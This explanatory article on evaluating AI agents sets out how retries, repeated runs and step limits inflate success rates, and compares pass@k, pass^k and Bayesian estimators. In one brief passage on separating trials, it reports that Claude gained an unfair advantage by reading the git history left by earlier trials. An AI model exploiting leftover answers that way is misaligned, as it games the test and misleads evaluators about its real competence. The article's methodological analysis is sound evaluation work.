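# Separating planning ability from retry ability in the evaluation of AI agents

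## What an agent evaluation measures and where retries enter it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions. Today it is usually a large language model with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. In an agent evaluation, a tester gives the agent many jobs and checks whether it finishes each one. The share it finishes is its success rate, which is often the only number readers see.

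An agent may complete a task because it predicted what its actions would do, or because the test allowed retries until something worked. A success rate counts both cases the same way. That may be enough for a task such as repairing a program on a spare machine, but it isn't for a bank transfer, where the agent can retry only after the money has been sent.

There is not yet much common practice in this area. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until 31 March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, excludes agents from its scope. Much of its advice also applies to agents, but they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the set-up of the test environment.

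### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an agent must book the cheapest direct flight from Oslo to Rome on a given Friday. The *task* is that job, with its starting conditions and criterion for success. The *environment* is whatever the agent can act on, here a copy of an airline's reservation database. The *model* is the trained network that produces text. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and stops it at a limit. A *step* is one action by the agent and the environment's response. An *attempt* is one run from the starting state to the final score. The *scorer*, a program or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

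Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same scheme but calls an attempt a trial and a scorer a grader. Other sources call an attempt a run, rollout or episode. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, a tester combines a dataset of tasks, a solver (here, the agent) and a scorer, and can limit the messages, tokens, time or money the agent may use.

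Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A harness that allows more attempts can therefore raise the success rate with no change in the model. Anthropic also separates the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide often advises grading what the agent produced rather than the route it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. That is sound advice for people building a product, but a scorer that looks only at the final database gives the same mark to an agent that booked the right flight at once and to one that first booked and cancelled four wrong flights.

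The arithmetic makes the loss plain. With $M$ tasks and $n$ attempts at each, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The usual rate is the average,

$$\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{ij},$$

which estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt contributes a single 0 or 1, however many wrong turns it contained. The transcripts do hold the wrong turns, and the UK AI Security Institute increasingly analyses them alongside its pass rates, partly because a bug in a test can hold an agent back and make it look weaker than it is.

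### Planning, retrying and twenty doors

*Planning*, or lookahead, means choosing actions by predicting their consequences before taking them. A *retry* is acting again towards the same goal after an earlier action or attempt has failed. *One-shot competence* is the probability that an agent reaches the goal on its first and only attempt, with no undo or reset available. A *reset* returns the environment to an earlier state.

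In a hypothetical test, an agent must find the one door out of a corridor with 20 closed doors. A sign on the wall gives enough information to work out which door it is. One agent reads the sign and opens the right door, while another ignores the sign and opens doors at random. If agents can return to the corridor after a wrong door and try again without limit, both score 100%, but if the first wrong door ends the attempt, the agent that guesses scores only 5% on average.

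The comparison also includes an agent that understands half the sign and narrows the choice to four doors, and a guesser that forgets which doors it has tried and may open the same wrong one twice. The table gives each agent's chance of getting out within a given number of tries.

| Agent | 1 door | 5 doors | 10 doors | 20 doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduces the door | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
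| Narrows the choice to 4, then guesses among them | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses, remembers the doors it tried | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Guesses, forgets the doors it tried | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The forgetful guesser chooses from all the doors again on each try, so its chance of success within $n$ tries is $1 - 0.95^n$, and it needs about 90 tries to reach 99%. The agent in the second row is perhaps the most instructive, because its score with five tries is indistinguishable from that of the agent that solved the puzzle, but it fails three times in four when allowed only one.

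A success rate can't show whether an agent planned or retried, even when the limit on attempts is reported with it. Suppose a tester reports 25% and adds that the agent could open five doors. The guesser with a memory would score 25%, but so would an agent that can read the sign in one run out of four and opens no doors in the others. If the limit were one door, the guesser would drop to 5% and the other agent would stay at 25%. Telling them apart therefore takes a different test or the transcripts.

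A success on the first try doesn't prove that an agent planned, either. The guesser gets out on the first try one time in twenty by luck, and with two doors it would be one time in two. An agent might also remember the answer from its training data. To address this concern, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names of objects in well-known planning puzzles with random strings. Its broader criticism is that people credit agents with planning based on end-to-end success rates, which measure only whether the agent completed the task. An attempt can reach the goal despite an illegal move, and a failed attempt may have broken one small rule near the end or never have come close. The older field of automated planning has a stricter test, which a program can apply: every action must be possible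 in the state in which the agent takes it, and the last state must satisfy the goal.

The distinction between planning and retrying matters little when failed attempts are harmless, but it matters when they can do damage. Outside a test, the damage is often mundane. For example, an agent sends a payment request, gets no confirmation and sends it again, and the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, measures such mistakes with an unsafe retry rate, the share of trials in which a retry after an unacknowledged failure duplicates an effect on an outside service. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues adapted a method in which agents learn from failed attempts, limiting it to a single attempt because a deployed agent cannot retry after an unsafe act. For this kind of work, the relevant measure is how well an agent does on its first attempt, but the published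 score may come from a test in which failure had no consequences. The same caution applies to time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, and it reflects any retries the underlying tests allow.

### Where retries enter

Retries enter an evaluation most plainly through the number of attempts. A tester runs the agent ten times on a task and counts the task as solved if any run succeeds. This is the standard rule in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a hacking test from a public collection of evaluations built on Inspect. The rule also applies across alternative wordings of the prompt, so one success under any wording is enough.

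In other designs the agent carries information from one attempt to the next. With the Reflexion method, it writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads the comment before trying again. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate such learning from "the benefit of another chance" by comparing it with memory-free retry, in which the same agent starts over with no text from its failures. The two guessers in the corridor differ in the same way. Having twenty tries instead of one raises the forgetful guesser's chance of success by 59 percentage points, all of it from the extra chances, and memory adds the remaining 36.

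Retries within an attempt do not count as additional attempts. An agent types a command, reads the error message, types a corrected command, and continues until it succeeds or exhausts its *interaction budget*, the largest number of steps the test allows within one attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of what reinforcement learning adds to an agent, writes this budget as $T$ and varies it separately from $k$, the number of attempts. This separation is worth keeping because five attempts of ten steps and one attempt of fifty steps contain the same number of steps, but the last step of the long attempt can draw on forty-nine earlier results, while a step in a short attempt can draw on at most nine.

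How far a wrong step sets an agent back depends on whether the environment can return to an earlier state. Bai and colleagues let the agent return to the start of a task but never to a state in the middle, which they call reset without rollback. An agent that goes wrong at step 12 must get through the first 11 steps again, whereas a saved state would let it try different continuations from the same point. Testers can also count resets toward the agent's step limit. In the robot-planning experiments of *EMPIRIC* (2026), a reset counts as one environment step out of a total allowance of 10,000 or more, so resets are recorded but each uses little of the allowance.

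A harness may also allow retries. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, which documents Inspect's standard agent, describes a setting called "attempts" that defaults to one. If the tester sets it to three, the harness checks each submitted answer with the task's own scorer and lets the agent try again after a wrong one, up to three submissions in total. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a set of security and coding challenges, ends a challenge after three wrong submissions by default. With three submissions, the guesser in the corridor gets out 15% of the time instead of 5%, and the tester still counts one attempt.

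The UK AI Security Institute justifies the option by comparing the agent to an engineer, who may also try several fixes for a bug and check each against a set of tests. The comparison seems right for engineers who have such tests. But a reader has to look up a parameter to learn what "one attempt" meant, and the parameter can be wrong. Until a correction on 1 May 2026, the code for 3CB in Inspect Evals used each challenge's limit on turns as the agent's limit on submissions.

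Two other automatic retries give the agent no hint that it was wrong about the task. The standard agent can resend a request after a content filter blocks the model's output, and it can prompt the model to continue if it stops using its tools without submitting anything.

Under the definitions above, a model that drafts a plan, finds a flaw in it and drafts another before acting is planning rather than retrying, because no action has failed and the environment has not changed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make the same distinction: an agent's interaction history grows only when it calls the environment, however many times the model calls itself in between. Best-of-n sampling, in which a harness samples several candidate actions and a model chooses among them, also counts as planning if the model choosing cannot see the scorer's verdict, but if the scorer makes the choice, the agent has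 had n tries.

### Repeated measurements and second chances

Testers can repeat a task to measure an agent's success rate more precisely without giving the agent more chances to succeed. Agents behave differently from run to run, so an estimate from one run per task is noisy, and more runs reduce the noise. For the guesser with one door allowed, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points after 100 runs ($\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 100}$) and 0.2 after 10,000. The guesser's chance of finding the door remains 5% in every run.

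Repetitions become retries when the tester counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. If the guesser makes ten runs with one door each, the average score will be about 5%, but the expected score is 40% if the tester counts the task as solved when any of those runs gets out. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect by default averages the repeats of each task before combining the tasks. For 3CB, the tester has to request "at least 1" explicitly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

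Repeated runs can also measure consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) computes it for each task as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. The result is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. The guesser scores 0.81 because it fails 95% of the time.

An average over runs estimates one-shot competence only if the runs are separate. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, restarts both the environment and the agent's history for every attempt, and no attempt receives a solution or a verdict from an earlier one. The protocol permits a rerun only if an infrastructure fault spoiled the attempt, and the rerun must use the same task and random seed. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. The rule about faults requires an honest tester, because rerunning a "crashed" attempt when the agent caused the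 crash gives the agent a retry.

Separation can also fail by accident. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the git history (the log of changes to the code) from earlier trials.

### Acting to find out

Counting only first tries can also mislead, because an agent can get some information only by acting. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a certain film's director. An agent with a search tool looks up the film, learns the director's name and then looks up the director. The second search is not a retry of the first, because it depends on the first search's result, and no number of fresh attempts with one search each can replace the two searches done in sequence.

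Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish actions that inspect the world (epistemic) from actions that change it (ontic). If the sign in the corridor hangs around a corner, walking there to read it is part of a good plan. If there is no sign, and opening a door is the only way to learn anything about it, even the best possible agent scores 5% on the first try because of how the corridor is set up. So a low one-shot score counts against an agent's planning only to the extent that the agent could have chosen better using information available before it acted. Many actions both inspect and change the world. For example, running a half-finished program shows where it breaks, but may also overwrite a file.

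In engineering terms, an agent works in *open loop* when it carries out a fixed plan without observing the results, and in *closed loop* when it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. This distinction is different from the one between planning and retrying. A driver who steers by watching the road works in closed loop but need not have failed at anything. An agent that opens doors 1 to 20 in order can work in open loop, but its fixed plan requires no idea of which door is right. That plan succeeds every time in the harmless corridor and one time in twenty in the corridor with the drops.

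## How success rates change when several attempts are counted

Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on one task and it succeeds three times. The tester can report a 30% chance that a single attempt succeeds, a 92% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, or a 7% chance that two attempts both succeed. All three are sound estimates from the same ten runs, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which chance it refers to.

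### Definitions and estimators

For task $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent, so that nothing carries over from one to the next. Over $M$ tasks the three measures are

$$\text{pass@}1=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,k}.$$

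With $k=1$ they coincide. As $k$ grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

Nobody knows $p_i$, so the tester runs $n$ attempts at the task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts $c$ successes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of these attempts, and in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them every attempt failed. The share of groups with at least one success, and the share in which all $k$ succeeded, are therefore

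$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The tester estimates pass@k and pass^k for each task, then averages each over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1-21/252$, or about 0.92. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is $3/45$, or about 0.07.

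Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any $k$ of the $n$ attempts are themselves $k$ independent attempts, so each group of $k$ gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate, and averaging over the groups reduces the noise without introducing bias. The estimator for pass@k became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Chen and colleagues took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, but found that generating just $k$ programs per problem and checking whether any worked gave noisy results, so they generated 200 per problem and reported pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

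Putting the observed rate $c/n$ straight into the definitions, instead of counting, gives biased estimates when $k > 1$. For an agent whose true rate is 30%, pass@5 is 0.83. Over many repetitions of a ten-run test, the counting estimator averages 0.83, but $1-(1-c/n)^5$ averages only 0.76. For pass^k, the estimate is too high on average. This agent's true pass^2 is 0.09, but $(c/n)^2$ averages 0.11, because the average of a squared quantity exceeds the square of its average by the variance, here $p(1-p)/n$.

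Some explainers nevertheless give $(c/n)^k$ as the formula for pass^k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), for example, reports a pass^3 of 34.3% for an agent that rebooks flights correctly in 70 of 100 attempts. The error there is small, since 33.9% of the possible sets of three attempts contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 attempts, that share falls to 29.2%, but the formula still gives 34.3%.

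A larger error comes from raising a benchmark's overall success rate to the power $k$, which treats all tasks as equally hard. The explainer describes its 34.3% as the chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests. Cubing the average rate is correct if three customers make different requests, each picked at random. But pass^3 is the chance of handling the same request three times, which can be very different.

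### Two agents that both score 50%

Agent A succeeds half the time on every task. Agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 25% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| B: 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agents differ in how much $p_i$ varies across tasks, and two attempts per task are enough to estimate this variance. It equals pass^2 minus the square of pass@1. For agent A that is $0.25-0.25=0$, and for agent B it is $0.50-0.25=0.25$, the largest value possible.

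More attempts help agent A on every task but don't help agent B on any. The two agents are equally good for someone who has one randomly chosen job and only one attempt. Agent B becomes more useful if the tester has already run both agents on the same jobs, because the tester can tell from its results which jobs it can do, but can't do this with agent A's. A wide spread in success rates across tasks is therefore useful where mistakes are permanent, provided that the real job closely resembles one in the test.

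The spread doesn't measure planning, though. Agent B may have memorised the half of the tasks it solves, and Agent A may be planning as well as possible in an environment where success depends on a random factor it can't observe, as in the corridor without a sign.

The consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also separates the two, since agent A should get 0 and agent B gets 1. With the paper's five runs per task, however, agent A would average 0.2, because five flips of a fair coin can't split evenly.

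### What a high pass@k is evidence of

If the guesser in the corridor can open one door per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. An agent that scores a pass@50 of 92% on this test is therefore doing no better than guessing. Readers need to see the guesser's pass@k beside the agent's, and testers could usually calculate it when there are few possible answers.

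Most tasks have far more than 20 possible answers. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex asks for a function that decodes a string whose letters another function has rearranged in groups of three. Each program Codex wrote had a 0.5% chance of working, which gives a pass@100 of about 39%. Random characters would almost never form a working program, so even one success in 200 shows that the model had learned something relevant. The argument for reading pass@k as latent capability is that the model can produce the solution, and better training or a better harness might make it do so more often.

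Researchers who train models to reason rely on this reading. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, describes pass@k as the widely adopted measure of a model's "reasoning capability boundary" and treats pass@1 as a proxy for the reliability of the model's most likely line of reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares pass@256 before and after training with automatically checked answers. On this view, a drop in pass@256 means that training has shrunk the set of problems the model can solve, which can happen while pass@1 rises.

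*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) uses a decomposition to show how much a large $k$ magnifies rare successes. It considers every probability threshold between 0 and 1 and, for each, the share of tasks that the model solves with at least that probability. Pass@1 is the plain average of these shares over all thresholds. Pass@k is a weighted average, and its weight concentrates near zero as $k$ grows. At $k=50$, thresholds below 5% account for 92% of the weight. As $k$ goes to infinity, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has a nonzero chance of success.

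Another interpretation is that a high pass@k comes from luck plus a scorer that picks the winner. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle with access to the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works) choose the best of $k$ samples. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and produced at least one working program for 77.5% with 100 samples. When the researchers replaced the oracle by picking the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, 44.5% were right. This method captured about 7 of the roughly 40 percentage points gained from 100 samples, and the rest depended on having the answers checked.

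Testers may also tune the agent differently for the two measures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of one). For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples are more likely to include a working one. A pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may therefore come from different settings.

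Scorers also make mistakes, and a larger $k$ makes it more likely that they will accept at least one failed attempt. If an agent can't do a task at all but the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of its failures, the task has a pass@50 of 39%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that such false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve, whatever the budget. In its experiments, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers were penalized. Weaker models also had more false positives, so no number of tries could bring a weak model up to the single-try accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

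*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the ceiling as a formula. If a share $p$ of the samples is correct, and the scorer accepts correct samples at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$, the accuracy of the accepted samples is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose the guesser keeps trying until a scorer approves, and the scorer accepts every right door and 2% of wrong ones. The scorer eventually approves a door every time, but only 72% of the approved doors are right. Checking the same answer repeatedly and taking the majority verdict may not help. In the paper's constructed example, it lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%, because most of the wrong answers each have a more than 50% chance of being accepted on a single check.

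Success within $k$ attempts seems to show a latent capability when the task can't be solved by guessing and the scorer is sound. But it shows only that the model produces a solution at some low rate. That rate is the measure of one-shot competence, and raising $k$ hides it. Pass@k is more useful than the single-attempt rate for people who can recognise a success and discard failures without consequence. Programmers with good tests can do this, and so can some attackers, which is why $k$ matters in tests for dangerous capabilities.

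### Pass^k and current agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and changes orders or flight reservations in a database. It can take at most 30 actions. The scorer then compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. The request stays the same between repetitions, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Yao and colleagues left out agents that reflect on a failed attempt and start over, arguing that a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

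The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This drop is a sign of unreliability. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, however, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The agent must have solved a fair number of tasks nearly every time, so it lay somewhere between agents A and B.

Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the remaining 26, along with 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, to compare 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It found low consistency in all of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task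 in more ways.

Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability, and one track of the 2026 CAR-bench competition ranks entrants partly by pass^3. The Princeton maintainers also had to remove an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test set. Such a leak can raise pass^k as easily as pass@1, because an agent that has seen the answer can repeat it on every attempt.

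The newest results come from programming. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests for large code bases. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Seven models made five attempts at each task. Because $n$ and $k$ are both five, pass@5 is the share of tasks with at least one fully correct attempt, and pass^5 is the share for which all five attempts were fully correct.

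| Model | Fully correct attempts (pass@1) | At least 1 of 5 (pass@5) | All 5 (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 9% | 0% |

The models in the top two rows differ in the same way as agents A and B, but by less. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in all five attempts. On the tasks each model solved at least once, Opus succeeded in an average of 2.8 of the five attempts and Astra in 3.3.

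Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that a user who can check several attempts would favour Opus, and that one who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability. The second conclusion holds only if the user knows which 15 tasks Astra solves reliably. On a task picked at random, one attempt by Opus was slightly more likely to be fully correct, though the difference between the two models on the benchmark's main score, which gives partial credit, is not statistically significant.

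The protocol also includes a retry. The researchers reran attempts that reached the limit of 1,000 steps or the limit on output, rather than counting them as failures. This happened to 27 Opus attempts, and the paper lists none for Astra. Adding the 27 as failures would lower Opus's pass@1 from 26.6% to about 25%, a small change that narrows an already narrow lead.

### How much a single run can mislead

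Testers often run an agent once per task and report the result as pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much that score varies between runs. The study tested three coding models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

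Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. Tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic can still change which token the model chooses, and that choice affects everything after it. In one pair of runs on a problem from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both and then differed in one phrase. One run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. The agent has a well-defined average success rate over such runs, but in this case success depended on a small difference in wording rather than on planning.

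Pass@5 was much higher than pass^5. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used for its training, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, a larger model, had corresponding rates of 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% in the simpler of the two harnesses.

The paper's headline figure of up to 24.9 points is, according to its results section, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in the other harness. The introduction and conclusion call it the gap between the best and the worst case, but that can't be right, because DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart. The harness also mattered more than the retries. Devstral-2 succeeded in about 35% of single attempts in one harness and 64% in the other. The second harness allowed 500 tool calls instead of 100, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of that limit.

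Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside pass@1. At the noise level typical of their data, about 9 runs of the benchmark per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference between two agents at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These numbers assume a fixed set of tasks. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* was two to ten times as large as the uncertainty from run to run.

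Flawed or memorised tasks can make an agent look more reliable, and so more like agent B, than it is. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit that found problems in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, as well as signs that models had memorised solutions. Every agent always fails a task whose test rejects correct fixes, and an agent may always solve a task whose fix it has memorised.

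### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose dropping pass@k as a way of ranking models. Their method starts from the assumption that any success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a question, and updates it with the observed attempts. After $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate for that question is

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2},$$

and the spread of the updated distribution gives a credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. For three successes in ten, the estimate is 33% and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 61%. An evaluator averages the estimates over all questions, combines their uncertainties, and declares a winner only when the intervals of two models don't overlap.

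Since $(c+1)/(n+2)$ increases linearly with $c/n$, this method always ranks models in the same order as plain pass@1. It adds the interval and a measure of how many attempts a ranking needs. In a simulation with 30 questions and two artificial models whose true success rates were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts per question ranked the models correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

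Hariri and colleagues also had 11 real models attempt each competition mathematics problem 80 times. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On another, the averages were 27 and about 49. On a third, no method's ranking settled reliably within 80 attempts.

The researchers judged every method against the pass@1 ranking after 80 attempts, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against pass@k. A method that estimates pass@1 will naturally reach that ranking sooner than one that estimates something else. Agents A and B tie on pass@1 however many attempts the tester makes, and pass@10 rightly separates them. The result is still a reason not to use pass@k from a few runs to decide which model is better on a single try. The models in these experiments also answered questions rather than acting in an environment,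 so they could not try things out along the way.

### Retries that the counts leave out

If the forgetful guesser can try 100 doors per attempt, it gets out in 99.4% of attempts, and its pass^10 is 94%. With no limit on doors, its pass^k is 100% for every $k$. An agent can therefore reach a pass^k of 100% while using trial and error in every attempt.

This kind of trial and error appears in real transcripts. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent made 0.46 tool calls per task with nonexistent IDs, and an agent built on GPT-3.5 made 2.08. A failed lookup uses one of the 30 actions but doesn't change the database, so an agent that recovers from it can still get full marks. Some other mistakes can't be undone. An agent may exchange items from a delivered order only once, and Yao and colleagues describe an attempt that failed because the agent exchanged one of two items and then couldn't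 exchange the other. Repeating the attempt doesn't separate recoverable mistakes from permanent ones, though Zhai and colleagues' measure, PASS@(k,T), does include the step limit alongside $k$.

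## Trial and error inside a single attempt

A coding agent may run and repair its program many times within a single attempt, so pass@1 is not necessarily the chance that it gets a job right the first time. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven machine-learning research tasks for a single graphics card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 launched between 5 and 18 training scripts per run on average, depending on the task. Some of those launches may have been planned comparisons rather than repairs, and a single score per run doesn't show how many.

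### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent must add free delivery for orders of €50 or more to an online shop. A hypothetical run might go as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What it learns | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the function that sets the delivery fee | The fee is always €5 | Information |
| 2 | Looks up which parts of the shop use the function | Two do, and one passes the order total as text | Information |
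| 3 | Writes the new rule | Nothing yet | Foresight |
| 4 | Runs the tests | Error: the rule can't compare text with a number | Information |
| 5 | Converts the text to a number | Nothing yet | Correction |
| 6 | Runs the tests | Small gift-card orders get free delivery, because their totals arrive in cents | Information |
| 7 | Divides those totals by 100 | Nothing yet | Correction |
| 8 | Runs the tests | All pass | Information |
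| 9 | Submits | | |

The scorer records a success. Step 3 shows foresight because the agent chose the edit by predicting its effect, even though the prediction was wrong. Steps 5 and 7 also required some prediction, but they are retries because the agent made them in response to a failure. If step 3 had changed the live shop, some customers would have seen an error at checkout.

The agent could have avoided the first repair, because step 2 had already shown that one part of the shop passes the total as text. If no file mentions that gift-card totals arrive in cents, it couldn't have avoided the second without running something, and only the first counts against its planning. A reader can tell the two kinds of repair apart from a transcript, but has to judge what the agent could have known at each step.

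This agent succeeded with nine steps. With a limit of four, it could have read the function, looked up its uses, written the rule and submitted it, but it would have failed. Its pass@1 on this task therefore depends on the step limit the tester chose.

### Counting attempts and steps separately

Zhai and colleagues include the step limit in their measure, PASS@(k,T), which is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most $T$ steps. Testers can estimate it with the usual pass@k formula by counting successes among attempts limited to $T$ steps.

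With $k=1$, the measure is pass@1 with a stated step limit. With $T=0$, the agent can't use the environment and must answer from what the model already knows, so the measure reduces to pass@k for an ordinary question-answering model. As with pass@k, a very large $k$ gives the share of problems the agent can ever solve, here within $T$ steps.

The point on this grid that corresponds to one-shot competence depends on what each step does. If each step is a complete answer, such as a program submitted for scoring, then $k=1$ and $T=1$ allow exactly one try. If the steps are searches, $T=1$ allows the agent only one search before it answers. An agent that must send a payment can't do its job with $T=0$.

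Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and versions of it that they trained further on 200 questions. One version learned by imitating expert solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task repeatedly and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. The test contained 100 mathematics problems without tools, 100 questions that compare two things the agent can look up independently, and 100 "bridge" questions, like the earlier one about a film director's nationality, in which the second search depends on the first. The search tool returned one paragraph at a time from a set of ten, two of them relevant. For the search questions, they set limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches and sampled 64 fresh attempts per question at each limit to compute results for $k$ from 1 to 64.

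The table shows success on the bridge questions.

| Searches allowed | Original model, k=1 | Original model, k=64 | After reinforcement learning, k=1 | After reinforcement learning, k=64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 3% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 67% | 27.2% | 71% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 76% | 32.7% | 80% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77% | 33.5% | 81% |

The original model was about ten times as likely to succeed in one attempt with one search as in 64 attempts without any. It answered 67% of the bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts with one search each, so the second search added much less than the film example suggests. Perhaps the model could often guess the rest from one paragraph.

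Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, because the trained model's lead appears only at large $k$. With five searches and 64 attempts, it solved five bridge questions that the original model never solved and missed one that the original did solve. This is thin evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if neither model were better. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with the imitation-trained model, where the split was nine questions to one. On single attempts with five searches, the original model was about three points ahead of the version trained by reinforcement learning and about nine points ahead of the imitation-trained one.

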